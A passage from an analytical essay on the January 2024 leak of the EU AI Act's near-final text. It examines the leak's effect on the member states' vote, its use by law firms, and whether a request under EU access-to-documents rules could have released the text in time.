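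If she did have this duty, it did not cover information that had "already been made public". Bertuzzi's table was already online, so in their ordinary sense those words apply to any wording her document shared with his fourth column. Article 17 does not require the earlier publication to have been authorised. An institution could reply that one leak should not release all its staff from their duty, or that the exception would not cover anything in her file that was missing from his. The LIMITE guidelines contain no similar exception, so if her file carried that marking, they required her to consult the Council's General Secretariat even after Bertuzzi's post.

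## What the leak changed, and whether a lawful request could have done the same

Eleven days after Bertuzzi published the table, the ambassadors of all 27 member states accepted the text almost unchanged, so the leak did not prevent the deal. It is harder to tell whether the leak ever put the deal at risk, because France had already been campaigning for changes since December.

### The risk to the agreement

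To stop the law, France needed a blocking minority, which takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have almost half of the population, so they needed only one more country, of any size. Without Germany, France and Italy have less than 30%, so they would have needed at least two more countries with roughly 7% of the population between them.

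Germany's position therefore mattered most. Publyon (2024), a public affairs consultancy, wrote in January, before the leak, that the first technical meeting of the year had reportedly gone smoothly and that it had found no attempt by the three governments to change the text. It expected Germany to abstain at worst, and thought this would end the trio's chance of blocking the law. (That is doubtful, because an abstention in this kind of Council vote has the same effect as a vote against.)

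The mood was worse after the leak. On 23 January Irish Legal News relayed a Euractiv report that France was pushing to delay the vote. Mangin reported that Paris and Berlin wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI, and that some governments wanted a smaller role for the AI Office, the new Commission body that would supervise those models. By 30 January several governments had left open whether they would support the text, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council attempts to reassure other Member States* (2024).

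The leak should not be blamed for this, because governments had received the full text on 21 January and would have started arguing about its wording that week anyway. Their main complaint also predated the leak. Bertuzzi reported that France, Germany and Italy had earlier asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for powerful models, to protect companies such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

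The opposition then collapsed, which reporters attributed mostly to domestic politics. Agence Europe reported that Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, announced on 30 January that Berlin would support "an acceptable compromise". According to Bertuzzi, Wissing's coalition partners had left him isolated. Italy wanted to avoid a public fight while it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic. In France, the culture ministry opposed the economy ministry's critical line because it was worried about copyright holders, and the interior ministry opposed it because it liked the exceptions for the police. None of these accounts attributes a change of position to the leak.

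Observers disagreed about how close the law came to failing. Sidley reported that EU officials saw "no chance" of the text not being adopted, but it published this on 1 February, after Germany had decided to support the text. Bertuzzi thought approval had been uncertain until the last few days. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Tech Monitor after the leak that a Franco-German blocking minority was unlikely but possible. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU member states approve final wording of AI Act*, suspected that some of the "political sabre-rattling" was for show.

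Concessions would be better evidence of harm, because if publication had strengthened the objectors, they should have won changes to the text after 22 January. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* quotes a source who said there were few last-minute changes. It also reports that France dropped its objections after obtaining regular updates of the computing threshold for the most powerful models and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. The French economy ministry said it supported the text because it had "been heard". Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), a short notice from a digital policy think tank, says instead that France backed down on both the threshold and copyright transparency.

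The documents mostly support Open Future. The leaked draft already required the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changed, and the Council of the European Union's note of 26 January already described a recital protecting trade secrets. France may have won these points during the January drafting, but it seems to have gained little from the final week of pressure beyond a declaration accompanying the agreement. Austria and Slovakia also got only statements setting out their concerns.

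One argument for waiting is that the leak made last-minute lobbying easier, by giving the wording to lobbyists who did not already have it. Bertuzzi reported that the Belgian presidency resisted French attempts to postpone the vote and kept a tight timetable, partly to limit such lobbying and partly to leave time for the lawyer-linguists. But the presidency was also offering governments a yes-or-no choice, so lobbyists could ask for little except a rejection of the whole law. Keeping a timetable short enough to prevent lobbying also leaves too little time for ordinary scrutiny.

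### Who used the text, and how much time they gained

Law firms were the quickest to respond. Akin Gump's *Leaked Drafts of EU Artificial Intelligence Act Shed Light on its Implications* (2024) is dated 22 January, the day of the leak. The next day, Clyde & Co's *AI Act leaked* (2024) gave clients five key points and stated that the law had "now been finalized", although nobody had yet voted on it. Schönherr put the names, phone numbers and email addresses of two of its lawyers on the cover of its copy of the text.

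The leak was good marketing for these firms, but it was also useful to their clients. *Leaked Draft of EU AI Act Sheds Light on Proposed Regulation* (2024), a guide from the Swiss firm Homburger, described the drafts as the "first clear picture" of how the law would probably work. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told The Next Web that companies should set up a compliance task force and start with the most complex parts of the law. Andreas Splittgerber of the law firm Reed Smith hoped the law would not become an "EU innovation stopper". People who sell advice have an interest in making new rules sound urgent, so these reactions are clearer evidence that the text was useful to advisers than that companies needed it in January.

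Political use of the leak is harder to find. The nearest example is the complaint by German parliamentarians about facial recognition on recorded footage, but the rule they objected to went into the final law unchanged.

How much time these readers gained depends on when they could have read an official version. The presidency sent its note to the ambassadors on 26 January, but marked it LIMITE. Parliament's internal market committee published the consolidated text on 2 February, the day of the vote, according to DataGuidance's *EU: AI Act signed by Coreper* (2024). The law firm Baker McKenzie also says the text was published after the ambassadors' vote.

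The Danish parliament then published a copy of the presidency's note, with LIMITE still printed on its pages. The digital minister had sent the note to members with a covering letter, *Orientering om aftale om forordning om kunstig intelligens* (Bjerre, 2024), which mentions that the final text was already public. The parliament's label dates her letter 7 February, but the letter itself is dated 1 March. On 9 February, the foreign minister forwarded a ministry briefing on the deal (Rasmussen, 2024, *Aftale om forordning om kunstig intelligens*).

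| Version | Date in 2024 | Readers | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertuzzi's table and Caroli's consolidated text | 22 January | everyone | 0 |
| Presidency's note to ambassadors | 26 January | governments | 4 |
| Parliament committee's consolidated text | 2 February | everyone | 11 |
| Danish parliament's copy of the note | 7 February at the earliest | everyone | at least 16 |

The public therefore got the text eleven days earlier. This made almost no difference to a company preparing to comply, which had 377 days before the bans took effect instead of 366.

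The eleven days mattered much more to anyone who wanted to influence a vote. Without the leak, the general public would not have seen the text before the ambassadors decided. Parliament's committees had scheduled a vote for 13 February, so the leak doubled the public's time with the text before that vote, from 11 days to 22. It also gave the public 51 days instead of 40 before the full Parliament voted on 13 March.

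### Whether a request would have worked

The General Court had ruled in *De Capitani* that institutions could not keep trilogue tables secret as a class, so in principle anyone could have requested the AI Act table under Regulation 1049/2001. Four campaign groups had tried this two years earlier with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of the largest online platforms.

LobbyControl's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2023), which the German group filed with FragDenStaat, SOMO and Corporate Europe Observatory, sets out what happened. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Parliament dealt with a request* (2023) adds what Parliament was doing in the meantime. Together they give this sequence for 2022:

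- **3 February:** A leaked copy of the previous day's trilogue table appears on Twitter.
- **7 February:** The groups ask Parliament for the latest table.
- **8 February:** Parliament sends a link to the table from the first trilogue, on 11 January, and describes it as all the information available.
- **26 February:** The groups ask Parliament to review its answer, pointing out that leaked documents show the table is out of date.
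- **16 March:** Parliament consults the Council and the Commission, which had written the table with it.
- **18 March:** Parliament extends its deadline to 11 April.
- **24 and 25 March:** The Commission and the Council reply.
- **Late March:** The negotiators agree on the law.
- **27 April:** Parliament releases the table of 25 February in full.

The groups received everything they had asked for, but only 79 days after asking, about a month too late to use it. Even their lawful request relied on a leak, because they used a newer, leaked table to prove that Parliament's first answer was wrong.

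Parliament blamed the wrong first answer on an administrative error. It attributed the later delay to assessing the document, consulting the other two institutions, and a campaign that had brought in many similar requests. It also said that one of those institutions had been reluctant to release the table during the negotiations.

Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, rejected these explanations. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot force them to act. O'Reilly found it difficult to see how checking one column of one document could take more than 15 working days. Parliament had waited until two days before its first deadline to consult the others, and it took another month to decide after they replied. Similar requests for the same table should not have added much work. LobbyControl suspected that Parliament had delayed on purpose. O'Reilly found no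 evidence of this, but in July 2023 she ruled that the delay was maladministration.

She made no formal recommendation, because Parliament had already released the table, but she advised it to consider publishing such tables without waiting for requests. FragDenStaat's *EU Ombudsman condemns EU Parliament for delayed FOI responses* (2023) also stressed this point.

The delay probably did not affect everyone equally. LobbyControl cited Swedish government documents and a German government answer to a parliamentary question, in which technology companies asked for changes to particular articles and compromise proposals during the trilogues. It inferred that the companies had seen the tables. They might have learned about the proposals in conversation instead, but either way they knew enough to lobby on the details.

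With the AI Act, even an answer given on time could have come too late. An institution has 15 working days to respond to a request, and may take another 15 in exceptional cases. The ambassadors voted nine working days after the leak. If an institution had registered a request on Monday 22 January, its answer would have been due by 12 February, ten days after the ambassadors voted and one day before the committees did. With an extension, the deadline would have been 4 March. If the institution had then refused and the applicant had asked for a review, the second answer would have been due on 25 March at the earliest, after the full Parliament had voted.

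Asking sooner would not have helped, because the drafters did not finish the text until 21 January. The time limits are maximums, though, and the regulation requires institutions to handle requests "promptly". LobbyControl argued that a couple of days should be enough for a trilogue table, which seems right because the courts had already settled most of the legal questions. So a request could have worked in January 2024, but only if the institution had wanted to release the text quickly.

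The best evidence of whether it would have wanted to comes from a wider inquiry that O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, opened in October 2023. In her opening letter, *How the European Parliament, the Council of the EU* (2023), she acknowledged that complaints to her office were a limited sample and did not necessarily reflect how the institutions treated requests overall. She therefore asked the institutions for their records on three recent laws: the Digital Markets Act, a reform of emissions trading and a directive on minimum wages.

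The European Ombudsman published the result on 3 December 2024 in her *Decision on how the European Parliament, the Council of the European Union*. Parliament had received only five requests, too few to judge. The Council had received 101. It released 325 documents in full (about 78%), released 47 in part and withheld 46. It met the 15-day limit on average. The Commission was late in about half the cases, once by roughly 120 working days.

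For the AI Act, the Council's refusals matter more than the fairly open record these figures suggest. In 32 cases the Council cited the need to protect a decision it had not yet taken, including for documents about its negotiations with Parliament. It argued that disclosure would bring outside pressure and make agreement less likely. O'Reilly found that these reasons were generic and that the EU courts had already rejected them. An applicant who asked for the AI Act table days before a contested vote might well have received the same answer. Going to court would not have helped in time, since De Capitani waited almost three years for his judgment on the Europol tables.

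The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* (case 318/2024/TM) did concern the AI Act, but it was about papers held by the Commission's trade department, not trilogue tables.

### Practice since the leak

The Council has made some changes, which Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, listed in an August 2025 letter, the European Ombudsman's *Follow-up to the suggestions in the above-mentioned inquiry* (2025). The Council had decided to publish more legislative documents as soon as it circulated them, and to publish references to its working papers so that people would know what to request. It was also revising its internal guide on transparency. Anjinho welcomed these changes but repeated that the Council's refusals had lacked concrete arguments and evidence.

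The negotiations on the AI omnibus suggest that these changes did not extend to trilogue papers. The specialist press covered the talks closely from the start, so readers with a subscription could follow much of the bargaining. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act* drew on a presidency note of 9 January 2026 that the agency had seen. Later that month, Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* described the presidency's first compromise draft before national officials discussed it on 30 January. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reported individual governments' positions, such as France's lone support for dropping a duty to register certain systems.

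Governments set their negotiating position on 13 March, before the trilogues had produced a final text. In April the presidency asked the ambassadors for a revised mandate in a note (Council of the EU, 2026). The note was again marked LIMITE, and a copy is on Table.Media's website. It lists five topics for a trilogue on 28 April, including a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, and refers to a four-column document in which some rows were still yellow.

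The same news service also hosts a LIMITE paper of 10 July 2023 from the Council of the European Union, which the presidency wrote to prepare for an AI Act trilogue. These copies and the Digital Markets Act table on Twitter make Bertuzzi's decision look less unprecedented than he thought. His leak was unusual because it contained a whole law in nearly final form. It was also less risky than leaking a preparatory paper, which can show the other side where a negotiator might concede.

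Many of the Council's restricted papers eventually become public. Its register now contains the AI Act notes of 24 November 2023 and 26 January 2024, both marked LIMITE. The files show when officials wrote them but not when the Council released them, so their presence in the register is no evidence that the public could have read them before the votes.

People still have to request trilogue papers that are not in a register. In March 2025, seven years after winning his case against Parliament, De Capitani (2025) wrote to it again to request the agendas and documents of the trilogues held between 11 February and 22 March. Parliament registered his message on 24 March and told him it would handle the request within 15 working days.
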